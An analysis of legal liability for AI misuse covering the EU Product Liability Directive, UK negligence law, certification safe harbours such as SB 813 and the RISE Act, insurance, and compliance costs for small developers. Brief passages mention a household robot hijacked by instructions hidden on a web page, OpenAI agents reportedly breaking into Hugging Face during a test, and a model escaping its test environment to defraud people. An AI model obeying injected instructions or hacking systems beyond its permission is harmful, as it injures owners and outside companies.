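Her claim under the directive fails because she has lost only money and has suffered no injury or damage to her property or data. The preamble states that "pure economic loss" of this kind does not by itself trigger liability. If the fraud left her with a medically recognised depression, she could claim for the illness, including the cost of therapy. She still could not recover the €40,000, because that loss caused the depression rather than resulting from it.

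Even the claim for depression would require a defect. The developer would argue that the model imitated a voice accurately, as the fraudster wanted, and that a manufacturer doesn't have to make its product safe against use in fraud. The claimant might reply that the public is entitled to expect a voice-cloning tool to check that the speaker has consented. This argument is reasonable, but no court has ruled on it under the new directive.

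A scam that relied on written text would raise another problem, because the preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that its chatbot's answers are information too. The victim would have to base her claim on the software that produced the answers.

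The stroke patient from the American ransomware case would have a stronger claim, because she suffered a physical injury. She would still have to prove a defect and a causal link. If she did, Article 13 would prevent a court from reducing the developer's liability as a manufacturer on the ground that the attacker's crime also contributed to her injury.

### A hacker takes over a household robot

Suppose a hacker finds a security flaw in an AI-controlled household robot and drives it into its owner at the top of the stairs. The owner breaks her hip, and her medical costs and lost earnings come to €60,000.

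This case is much closer to what the drafters had in mind. A broken hip is a recognised kind of damage, and the preamble mentions third parties who exploit a cybersecurity weakness. The owner would have to show that the weakness made the robot less safe than people are entitled to expect. She could then collect the full €60,000 from the manufacturer, even if the hacker was mostly to blame.

If the manufacturer could have supplied a security update but didn't, it could not avoid liability by showing that the flaw became dangerous only after the sale. If it did supply one and the owner carelessly ignored it, the court could reduce her compensation or refuse it altogether. For instance, if the court put a quarter of the blame on her, she would receive €45,000.

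The company that made the robot may have bought its AI model from another developer. Suppose the hacker took control by hiding instructions on a web page that the robot read, and that the model was defective because it obeyed them. The owner could sue both companies, which would be jointly and severally liable. If either was outside the EU, she could also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. The companies could argue between themselves about who should bear the cost, although a small software supplier can agree in advance with its customer that the customer won't try to recover the money from it.

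Both companies might claim that nobody could have discovered the flaw with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Most countries allow this defence, but Finland plans to exclude it. It would probably fail here, because researchers have known since 2022 that hidden instructions can hijack language models. It would be more likely to succeed if the attack were of a wholly new kind.

The directive deals less well with an AI agent that hacks an outside company during a test. Stanciuc mentions the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. A company cannot claim under the directive for its own losses, and a developer can escape liability by proving that it neither put the model on the EU market nor used it commercially there. Van Sparrentak's proposal to cover testing and development would address this gap only if companies could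 also sue.

### What national fault law still covers

People and companies that the directive does not cover can still sue under national law for harm that someone caused through fault, though their chances vary by country. French law requires anyone whose fault causes damage to compensate for it, and that can include purely financial losses. The defrauded mother could therefore sue there, but she would have to prove that the developer was at fault and that this caused her loss.

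German law is less generous to a victim who has lost only money. It usually allows claims for careless harm to life, health or property, but not for financial loss alone. The victim could recover if the developer had broken a law meant to protect people like her from such loss, or had deliberately harmed her in a way that offended public policy. Courts have not settled which duties in the AI Act, if any, protect individuals in this way.

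Michot and Kristensen report some doubt about whether Germans can keep using fault law alongside the directive when a product is defective. This matters to businesses because German fault law covers property used for work. Fault claims will probably survive, because the directive preserves claims based on something other than a defect, and the Court of Justice accepted in 2002 that fault claims could exist alongside the 1985 version.

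### How many countries are ready

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive, and many will be late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that three had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft laws, and seven had taken only initial steps. It found no progress in the other five, which include Spain and Greece.

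Germany's parliament passed its product liability law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). At least four countries have now passed such laws. The Netherlands and Slovakia were also well advanced in the summer, but Januschewsky found on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Michot and Kristensen expect a long delay in France, which took more than ten years to transpose the 1985 directive.

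If a country has not transposed a directive into national law, a victim generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. Where they cannot make the law fit by interpretation, the victim may have to sue the government for failing to transpose the directive.

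### Britain: negligence and other people's crimes

Northern Ireland has to adopt the directive under its post-Brexit arrangements, but Great Britain does not. According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, Northern Ireland has the same deadline as the member states. Faegre Drinker found in June that Northern Ireland had made no significant progress towards adopting it.

In the rest of the UK, a victim of misuse would probably start with a negligence claim. The courts do not usually hold one person liable for failing to stop another from doing harm. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals broke into an empty cinema and started a fire that damaged the buildings next door. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owners were not liable, because they had no reason to expect a fire.

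Lord Goff described some exceptions in that case. A person may owe a duty if he has a special relationship with the victim or control over the wrongdoer, or if he creates a source of danger that others may well set off. He illustrated the last exception with a man who is known throughout his village to store fireworks in an unlocked shed. Some boys get in, set off the fireworks and burn down the house next door.

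A developer that releases a model able to write working ransomware, with weak safeguards, looks somewhat like the man with the fireworks. It could reply that the model has many harmless uses and that the user, unlike the boys, intended serious harm. A developer that can suspend accounts also has some control over its users. In *Dorset Yacht* (1970), the courts found a duty based on control when officers failed to supervise young offenders who escaped and damaged a yacht. But the officers had custody of the offenders, and so had far more control over them than a company has over its customers.

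The stroke patient could therefore seriously argue that the developer owed her a duty, though she might well lose. If she won, she could normally collect all her damages from the developer. The defrauded mother's claim would be much weaker. English law rarely allows negligence claims for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the victim, and she had never dealt with the developer.

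A victim of AI-assisted fraud in Britain would have a better chance of recovering her money from her bank than from the AI developer. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. A government can therefore protect fraud victims without deciding whether an AI developer was to blame, but this scheme gives the developer no reason to improve its safeguards.

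### Is software a product in Britain?

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, much as the old European directive did. It defines a product as "any goods or electricity" and does not mention software. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a case about a faulty tax program, an appeal judge suggested that a disk containing a program counts as goods but the program alone does not. The Court of Justice treated downloaded software as goods in a British case in 2021, but it did so under a law on sales agents, not product liability.

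The injured robot owner could probably sue the company that made the robot, since the machine is clearly goods and its software is part of it. Suing the developer of the model inside would be harder, because she would have to show that the model was itself a product. The robot's maker could escape liability if the defect arose only after it supplied the machine. The Act has no equivalent of the European rule on missing security updates, though a flaw present from the start would still count as a defect.

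The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, is reviewing these rules. Michot and Kristensen reported in May 2026 that it was consulting on reforms covering many of the same issues as the EU directive. Treating software as a product would help the robot owner sue the model's developer, but it would help the defrauded mother only if Parliament also allowed claims for purely financial loss, which the EU chose not to do.

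The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that explains how existing English law applies to new technology, began consulting in January 2026 on a draft statement about liability for harm from AI. The draft starts from the premise that an AI system is not a legal person, so a victim must find a human or a company to sue. The taskforce's statements do not bind the courts, but judges have relied on them. For example, the High Court cited the taskforce's 2019 statement on cryptoassets when it decided that bitcoin counts as property.

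## Certificates and insurance as protection against misuse claims

A victim can usually sue a developer even if the developer holds a government permit or has passed an outside audit. Depending on the law that created it, the permit can have no effect on liability, serve as evidence that the developer took reasonable care, or block the victim's claim.

American law already gives two kinds of FDA approval different effects on injury claims. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician had lost her hand and forearm after a clinic injected her with a drug for nausea. The Supreme Court let her keep her damages although the FDA had approved the drug's label. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter had burst inside a patient during an operation, and the Court rejected his claims because the FDA had approved the device. Congress had barred states from adding their own safety requirements for approved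 devices but had not done so for prescription drugs. When a statute is silent, courts generally treat compliance with safety rules as evidence of care, which a jury may find insufficient.

The permit proposals of 2023 and 2024 offered developers no protection from lawsuits. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework and the Center for AI Policy's bill both combined permits with liability, although Mowshowitz notes that the Center's strict liability had an exception for "bona fide error". A developer that passed the S. 5616 review would presumably have used the result as evidence in an ordinary negligence case. In 2025 some drafters instead offered protection from lawsuits to developers that accepted oversight or disclosed more.

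### Ball's exchange

Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a legislature create a commission to license private bodies that set standards for AI developers. These bodies would have technical expertise and be independent of the industry, and each would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer that opted in would choose a body, show that it met that body's standards, and undergo an annual audit. In return, nobody could sue it in tort over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. A developer that didn't opt in would remain under ordinary tort law.

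Suppose the developer in the hospital ransomware case had a certificate, but its filter for malicious code was somewhat worse than a careful company's would have been. That is ordinary negligence, so the stroke patient would get nothing from the developer. She could still sue if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, for example if managers had switched the filter off to save money and told the certifier it was running.

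The protection covers only tort claims over misuse by others. A certified developer could still face claims under civil rights or consumer protection law, and claims over its own use of a model. That use includes testing, so if a model escaped from the company's test environment and defrauded people, the victims could sue. The protection would probably also exclude claims over the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test.

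A developer could lose its protection if it stopped meeting the standards and the private body withdrew its certificate. The commission could also revoke the body's own licence for negligence, such as ignoring violations, and then every developer the body had certified would lose protection.

Ball also suggests a weaker version, in which certification might block claims only for incidents below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, either the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise, or the developer would have no protection. He expects some companies would decline a weaker offer.

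His main argument is that AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone. A power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not if a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. He adds that almost any human act is a foreseeable use of human-level intelligence, so foreseeability would hardly limit a developer's liability. He also argues that juries would set the first safety standards and might blame the richest company in the chain instead of the most careless one.

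The comparison with the telephone is weaker than it looks, because a phone company only carries a fraudster's words, whereas a chatbot can write ransomware and its developer can train it to refuse. Ball also acknowledges that many of the protected platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. Under his proposal, AI developers would get similar protection but could choose whether to be regulated and by whom.

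### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced a similar plan, SB 813, in 2025. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), Fathom thought that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the expertise to act as certifiers.

The March 2025 version protected more people than Ball's plan would have. If a private body had certified a model or application, the certificate was a defence to claims for injury or property damage, whether or not anyone had misused the product. The defence covered careless deployers and users as well as developers, and failed only if the defendant's misconduct was intentional. The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the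 road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer.

The state's attorney general would have approved the certifiers but could not have changed their plans for assessing risk. Each certifier would have audited its own independence from the industry.

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. A victim could overcome it with contrary evidence, such as messages showing that staff ignored warnings about ransomware. The presumption would have changed little in a negligence case, where the victim has to prove carelessness anyway.

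Later amendments removed the presumption too. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, as given in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the fact that a developer was audited under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim over harm from AI. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the original bill, had argued that courts could already consider such evidence.

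The state will designate verification organisations, but nobody has to hire one. A developer is not liable merely for falling short of a standard. The Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria for designation. Verifiers may charge the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, the same day. From 2029 it bars unregistered auditors from auditing the systems and controls that companies need to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared California would diverge from national and international standards.

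### The RISE Act: immunity in return for disclosure

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in June 2025. The bill would give developers immunity for errors in licensed professionals' work for clients, and developers would not need a certificate to qualify.

To qualify, the developer would have to publish a "model card" before release, describing the product's training data, test results and limitations. It would also have to publish the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including hidden prompts and guidance for human raters. It could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. The developer would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures.

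The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault. Suppose it learns on 1 March that its medical assistant miscalculates doses for infants, and publishes nothing. If a doctor relies on the product and harms a baby on 20 March, the developer may still be immune. If the harm occurs on 10 April because the doctor had no warning, the developer loses its immunity. It would also lose immunity at any time if it had been reckless, and a court might well find that it was if it knew that babies were in danger.

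In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), a press release from her office, the senator says the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity". The client could still sue the professional, who often has malpractice insurance. This makes the exchange easier to defend than Ball's, where the only defendant left may be a criminal with no money. But if a doctor had acted reasonably, the patient's family might recover nothing from anyone.

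The bill went to the Senate commerce committee. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no co-sponsors and no action after the bill's introduction. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

| Proposal | What the developer does | Effect on a misuse claim | When protection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
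| Ball | Joins a private body and passes yearly audits | Blocks it | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence or loss of certification |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Has its model certified | Blocks it | Intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, after the April 2025 hearing | Has its model certified | Presumption of due care | Contrary evidence |
| SB 813, as enacted | May have an audit | Audit counts as evidence | The court decides how much weight to give it |
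| RISE Act | Publishes information and keeps it current | Blocks it only for errors in professionals' work for clients | Recklessness, wilful misconduct or harm from a late update |

### Would certifiers be strict enough?

Certifiers that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient, as the California committee pointed out. Credit rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The official inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

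Ball would use the threat of collective punishment to discourage companies from choosing lax certifiers. If a lax body certifies companies A and B, and B's model causes a disaster, the commission can revoke the body's licence, and A loses its protection too. He calls this a blunt instrument, meant for serious misconduct.

The threat of revoking a certifier's licence is less convincing if there are only two or three certifiers, because officials might hesitate to take a step that could expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once. Ball also does not specify whether revocation would apply to harm that had already happened. If it did not, the victims of B's model still could not sue B for ordinary negligence. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would raise similar worries about leniency, although very large developers would have to hire one.

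Ball answers the objection about unpaid victims by arguing that lawsuits compensate people badly. By his figures, only about half of the money from tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for people injured by vaccines. But that programme is funded by a tax on vaccines and doesn't require people to prove fault. Ball's plan has no such fund, so the stroke patient would give up her chance of half the money and get nothing in exchange. A legislature could fix this by creating a fund paid for by a levy on certified developers.

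Standards may also fall behind the technology. Ball thinks private bodies would adapt faster than a government agency, partly by using AI to write tests and monitor companies. He also observes that developers update their models almost weekly, so an annual audit could miss dozens of changes unless that monitoring worked. The California committee feared developers would do little beyond the minimum once certified.

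### How insurance would price misuse

Compulsory insurance would more directly help victims who would otherwise go uncompensated. Mowshowitz welcomed the clause in the Center for AI Policy's bill that let officials require it. Insurance can also make a developer more careful if the premium rises with the risk.

Suppose a developer has a 1-in-50 chance each year of owing $100 million for misuse. The expected annual loss is $2 million, and an insurer that adds 25% for costs and profit would charge $2.5 million. If better monitoring halved the chance of a claim, the premium would fall to $1.25 million, so the developer would save money if the monitoring cost less than $1.25 million a year.

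The Institute for Law & AI points out that this works only if the developer would otherwise have to pay. If a safe harbour blocked nine-tenths of claims, the premium would drop to $250,000 and the same monitoring would save only $125,000, even though the danger to the public would be the same. A legislature that combined Ball's protection with compulsory insurance would therefore weaken the incentive to monitor that the insurance creates.

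Insurers also have to tell careful developers from careless ones. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that they can, because insurers have struggled to do this for cyberattacks. Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers had little data. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 led them to double or triple many premiums. Insurers judged customers' security by questionnaire and set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its defences often paid no less for cover.

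Misuse of AI may be even harder to price, since the victim and the insurer may never learn that a hacker used a model. There are so few frontier developers that an insurer could inspect each one closely, but it would still have few past claims from which to estimate the chance of a loss.

### Rare disasters and the nuclear model

A house insurer can collect a small premium from each of a million owners and pay for the few hundred fires that occur each year. This method fails when there are few customers and a single loss could be enormous. Suppose each of ten developers has a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected annual loss is $10 million per developer, or $100 million in total. If premiums equaled the expected loss, the insurer would need 1,000 years to collect enough for one disaster.

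The insurer could instead find investors willing to put up the $100 billion. If they wanted an extra 5% a year for the risk, they would charge $5 billion a year, fifty times the expected loss. They could charge less if the same money also backed other kinds of insurance. Nobody knows the probability of a loss, and the same flaw might affect several developers in the same year.

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power and passed the Price–Anderson Act in 1957. The operator of each large nuclear plant now buys $500 million of cover from a pool of private insurers. If an accident costs more than that, every operator must contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor. The two layers together come to more than $15 billion. Operators owe nothing above that limit, and Congress would decide how to deal with the rest.

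The first layer easily covered the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, which cost insurers about $71 million. A disaster on the scale of Fukushima would exhaust both layers. Fukushima's operator has paid more than ten trillion yen in compensation, several times the American limit, and needed government support.

The shared second layer is probably the most useful part of this model for AI. Developers that had to pay for each other's disasters would have a reason to watch each other's safety work, as American nuclear operators have done through a joint institute since Three Mile Island. But ten developers paying $158 million each would raise only $1.6 billion. Each would have to promise about $1.5 billion to match the nuclear fund.

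The liability cap is harder to recommend. It makes the industry insurable by leaving the public to bear the largest losses, and Weil proposed strict liability and punitive damages so that developers would take those losses into account. The American government can also enforce nuclear insurance easily because operators need a licence, whereas frontier developers do not.

### What insurers were selling in 2026

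American insurers were moving towards excluding AI from ordinary business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition of generative AI broad enough to cover any trained system that can create text, images or code. If the chatbot developer's general liability policy contained the widest of these exclusions, the insurer could probably refuse to pay the stroke patient's claim.

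Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the new wording, but that even Verisk did not know how many had adopted it. Regulators had approved over 41% of filings for AI exclusions and rejected fewer than 1%, according to Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. The insurer Berkley had gone further in 2025 with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes.

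A policy that does not mention AI may still pay, and Jones Day (2026), a law firm, suggests that companies also check their cyber and technology policies. Insurers sometimes explicitly cover AI, but Fenwick, another law firm, finds that exclusions are more common. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London for losses when AI tools perform badly, which is a different risk from a customer using a working tool to commit a crime. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, expects some insurers to charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them. She knew of no leading case on how courts would interpret the exclusions.

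## What the rules would cost small developers

An AI exclusion in an insurance policy matters more to a start-up than to Microsoft, which could pay most claims from its own funds. Licensing and safety rules can also burden small companies more, but the effect depends on what a company does. Some small developers train their own modest models, others fine-tune another company's large model, and many build a product on a model they access over the internet.

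### Three kinds of small developer

At $1 per 10^18 operations, the price at which SB 1047's two thresholds coincided, a start-up that spent $50,000 training a language model would use 5 × 10^22 operations, which is below every threshold in the main proposals. It would need no permit and have no duties under the frontier laws, though an injured person could still sue it for negligence.

A model trained with $100,000 of computing reaches the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, so its developer must meet the basic documentation and copyright duties. At $1 million, it reaches the second tier of the Center for AI Policy's bill, which requires registration and monthly tests. As computing gets cheaper, smaller budgets will reach the same thresholds.

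The rules could also affect a company this small through its suppliers. S. 5616, a U.S. Senate bill from December 2024, would have required the Commerce Department to write know-your-customer standards for cloud companies and chip sellers with foreign customers. A start-up in Lyon that rented American servers would have had to disclose who owned it and where it would use the computing. The clause set no minimum order, so a customer training a tiny model might have had to disclose as much as one training a frontier model.

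A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model would have had no duties under SB 1047 unless it spent more than $10 million doing so, and the EU's one-third rule exempts almost any small firm. S. 5616 was the exception because it had no minimum. Under the Center for AI Policy's bill, a firm that fine-tuned a high-concern model might have needed separate permits to hold the weights, train the new version and release it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) argues that regulators could count extensive fine-tuning towards a threshold without burdening small organisations.

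But exempting the fine-tuner leaves the original developer responsible for the result, so that developer has a reason to be choosy about its customers. Mowshowitz notes that the Center's bill would also have scored applicants on their plans to stop fine-tuning and plug-ins from making a model more dangerous. A developer's safest plan might be to offer fine-tuning only to large customers with a long record. A small firm would then have no model to fine-tune, even though the law placed no duties on it.

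The American frontier bills mostly do not address companies that build products on other firms' models. But the Center's bill made it a misdemeanour to use a frontier model without a permit. Read literally, that provision might have applied to a start-up whose supplier had never obtained a permit.

In the EU, such a company may have more duties than either of the others. If five people build recruitment software on OpenAI's model and sell it under their own name, they are the provider of a high-risk system and must do the whole conformity assessment themselves. They also need information about the model that only OpenAI has. The AI Act requires the two companies to have a written agreement on this, and the law firm DLA Piper finds that the Digital Omnibus makes the chain of contracts more explicit. A small customer will usually still have to accept its supplier's standard terms.

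Suddenly losing access to a model could cost a product builder more than any paperwork. For example, Anthropic said the June 2026 export controls on Fable and Mythos meant it had to "abruptly disable" both models for all its customers to be sure of complying. The programmer Simon Willison, who quotes the statement on his blog, called the episode "nuts" (Willison, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across both industries. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig suggests that customers examine how deeply they have built such models into their products. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a start-up could have switched at once, but it would have had to retest its product on an older model.

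Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the preview of its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of "trusted partners". According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview. Until then, a start-up outside the group had to compete without the model against any rival that had access to it.

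### The same bill for two companies

Many compliance costs depend little on a company's size. A lawyer needs about as long to read a statute for a company with ten employees as for one with ten thousand, but the smaller company has less revenue to cover the fee.

The figures in this example are illustrative. Two companies each spend $300,000 on compliance before releasing a new model. Each expects the model to bring in half of the company's revenue over the next year, would break even without the compliance cost, and has cash equal to a quarter of its annual revenue.

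| | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $2 million | $2 billion |
| Cash at the start | $500,000 | $500 million |
| Compliance cost | $300,000 (15% of revenue) | $300,000 (0.015% of revenue) |
| Sales lost to a 60-day delay | $164,000 | $164 million |
| Cash left after 60 days | $36,000 | $335 million |
| Sales lost to a 90-day delay | $247,000 | $247 million |
| Cash left after 90 days | $47,000 short | $253 million |

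The delay costs both companies the same share of their revenue, but it ruins only the small one, which has already spent three-fifths of its cash on compliance. A large company has more models and would spend more on compliance, which makes the gap smaller than in this example, but it can also borrow more easily, which makes the gap larger.

The two delays match the review periods in the Center for AI Policy's bill and S. 5616. A company with $2 million in annual revenue would rarely have faced either delay as the developer of a new model. A training run that crossed the threshold in S. 5616 would cost $100 million at the computing price above, fifty times the company's annual revenue. The company would more often have faced a delay as a customer waiting for its supplier's model.

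### How much does the EU's AI Act cost?

The best-known estimates of a small company's costs date from 2021, when the AI Act was still a draft. A study for the European Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, found that compliance could raise the cost of an AI system by up to 17%. Mueller was an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the draft. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, he used the Commission's material to estimate the Act's cost at €10.9 billion a year by 2025. He also estimated that a business with €10 million in turnover would pay up to €400,000 in compliance costs for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits.

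CEPS objected that he had misused its numbers. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021) explains that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed were 10% of the total, and only to companies that had not already done any of the required work. Accounting for the first point alone cuts the estimated cost by 90%.

The €400,000 figure is easier to defend. CEPS had estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system, the written procedures for designing and testing its products. Maintenance would cost another €71,400 a year. CEPS suspects that Mueller added the highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance. That makes his figure a poor estimate of the typical cost per product, since later products can share the system, but a reasonable worst-case estimate for a start-up's first year.

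The Commission had left the cost of the quality system out of its own estimate. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) says that most companies making AI systems already had one, so including the cost would be "misleading". That assumption is reasonable for a maker of medical devices, but not for a company that five people founded last year.

Intellera's *An analysis of the cost of compliance with the AI Act* (2022) used several methods to estimate the cost for small firms, including one that allowed for savings from the EU's network of digital innovation hubs. According to Pellegrino's *The AI Act*, Intellera's model company had 150 staff, €23.2 million in revenue and about €3.4 million to spend on AI research and development. CEPS's highest set-up cost would be only 1.4% of such a company's revenue but nearly a tenth of its AI budget.

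All of these figures are forecasts. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still repeats two of the older ones, the 17% and the €400,000. The industry body DIGITALEUROPE estimates a total of €3.3 billion a year, much lower than Mueller's, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. DIGITALEUROPE has no obvious reason to underestimate, since the article uses the figure to argue for postponing the Act. It also puts the cost of the EU's cybersecurity rules at €60.2 billion a year, 18 times as much.

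### What happened to small firms under the GDPR

Economists have better evidence on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, because they can compare companies before and after it. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites, such as advertising and analytics firms. In the short run, the websites cut their use of suppliers by 15% and were more likely to drop small ones. A standard measure of concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted longer in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

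*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. About a third of the apps left after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Frey and Presidente (2022) compared companies in 61 countries by how much they sold to Europeans. Profits fell by about 8% on average among the exposed companies and by nearly twice as much at small technology firms, while the largest technology companies saw no significant change.

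These results apply best to the AI Act's high-risk duties, which, like the GDPR, cover companies of every size. They are a much weaker guide to frontier laws that cover only a handful of developers. Even under those laws, though, customers might drop smaller suppliers, as the websites did without being ordered to. A hospital worried about liability, for example, might prefer a chatbot from a famous company to one from a start-up, even if the law exempted the start-up.

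California's SB 53 and the Commission's enforcement powers are too recent for studies like these, but researchers can already count who is covered. CSIS found that in May 2026 Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 operations, from xAI and OpenAI, whose revenues would also bring them under SB 53's main duties. The true number is probably higher, since many leading models have no public estimate of training compute. It is still very small, and no company likely to be on the list is a small firm.

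### What relief small firms would get

The Center for AI Policy promised "support for small business" in its bill, which waived application fees for research, open-source projects and anyone on the fast track. The bill did not set the fees, and Mowshowitz thought any fee large enough to matter would be outrageous. Producing the evidence for an application would have cost more than the fee. The two-page fast-track form would have spared some applicants that expense, but it was for narrow tools, whatever the size of the company. Google could have used it for a weather model, but a start-up could not have used it for a general-purpose chatbot.

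S. 5616 offered small developers less. Its statement that new requirements should "not bar new entrants" only expressed Congress's opinion, and its definition of a developer made no exception for small firms. The bill also allowed a federal agency to give developers technical help. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The cluster might help small developers more than a fee waiver would, if the state pays for it.

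The EU has the most detailed relief for small developers. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) lists the main measures in Article 62 of the AI Act: priority access to "sandboxes", training, a channel for questions, and standard templates. A sandbox is a test environment in which a company develops its product under a regulator's supervision. If the company follows the regulator's guidance in good faith, it faces no fines under the Act, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. Small firms also pay lower fees for outside assessments.

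The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies it is whichever is lower, so a firm with €2 million in turnover could be fined at most €60,000. The Act as adopted in 2024 has no such exception for small providers of general-purpose models. In theory, the start-up that spent $100,000 on training could be fined €15 million, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

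The Digital Omnibus extended some of this relief. Small firms now get simpler documentation and a quality system scaled to their size, according to ECIJA's *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package*. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* adds that small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies, get capped fines and access to test environments. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 in June, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 27 July as the date the Omnibus would take effect.

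In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks that Brussels has mainly gained time. She may be too harsh about the quality system, which was the largest single item in CEPS's cost estimate for a small firm. A company's savings will depend on what the authorities accept as proportionate, and some countries were slow to appoint any. When the European DIGITAL SME Alliance called for a delay in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, only eight member states had clearly designated the authorities that small firms were supposed to consult.

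Under the Product Liability Directive, a customer such as a robot maker can waive its right to recover compensation from a software supplier with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover. An injured robot owner can still sue the supplier directly. The waiver also does not help a start-up that builds its own product on a large company's model, because the start-up is then the manufacturer.

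### Did large companies want a licence to keep rivals out?

Andrew Ng told an Australian newspaper in October 2023 that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. OpenAI and Microsoft had both called for licensing that year, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Their opposition is weak evidence for or against Ng's claim. A company that disliked regulation would have opposed the bill, and so would one that wanted rules mainly to hold back smaller rivals, because the bill exempted nearly all of those rivals.

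The effect on competition matters more than the motive, and the thresholds are a strong reply to concerns about that effect. *Defending Compute Thresholds* counted fewer than ten developers above 1.5 × 10^25 operations in early 2025. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that worries about innovation are weaker when a rule covers a few well-funded companies than when it covers many start-ups. According to the *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* from the Office of Representative Trahan, the draft behind the FRONTIER Act placed its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and would have charged fees only to large developers and the bodies that verify them.

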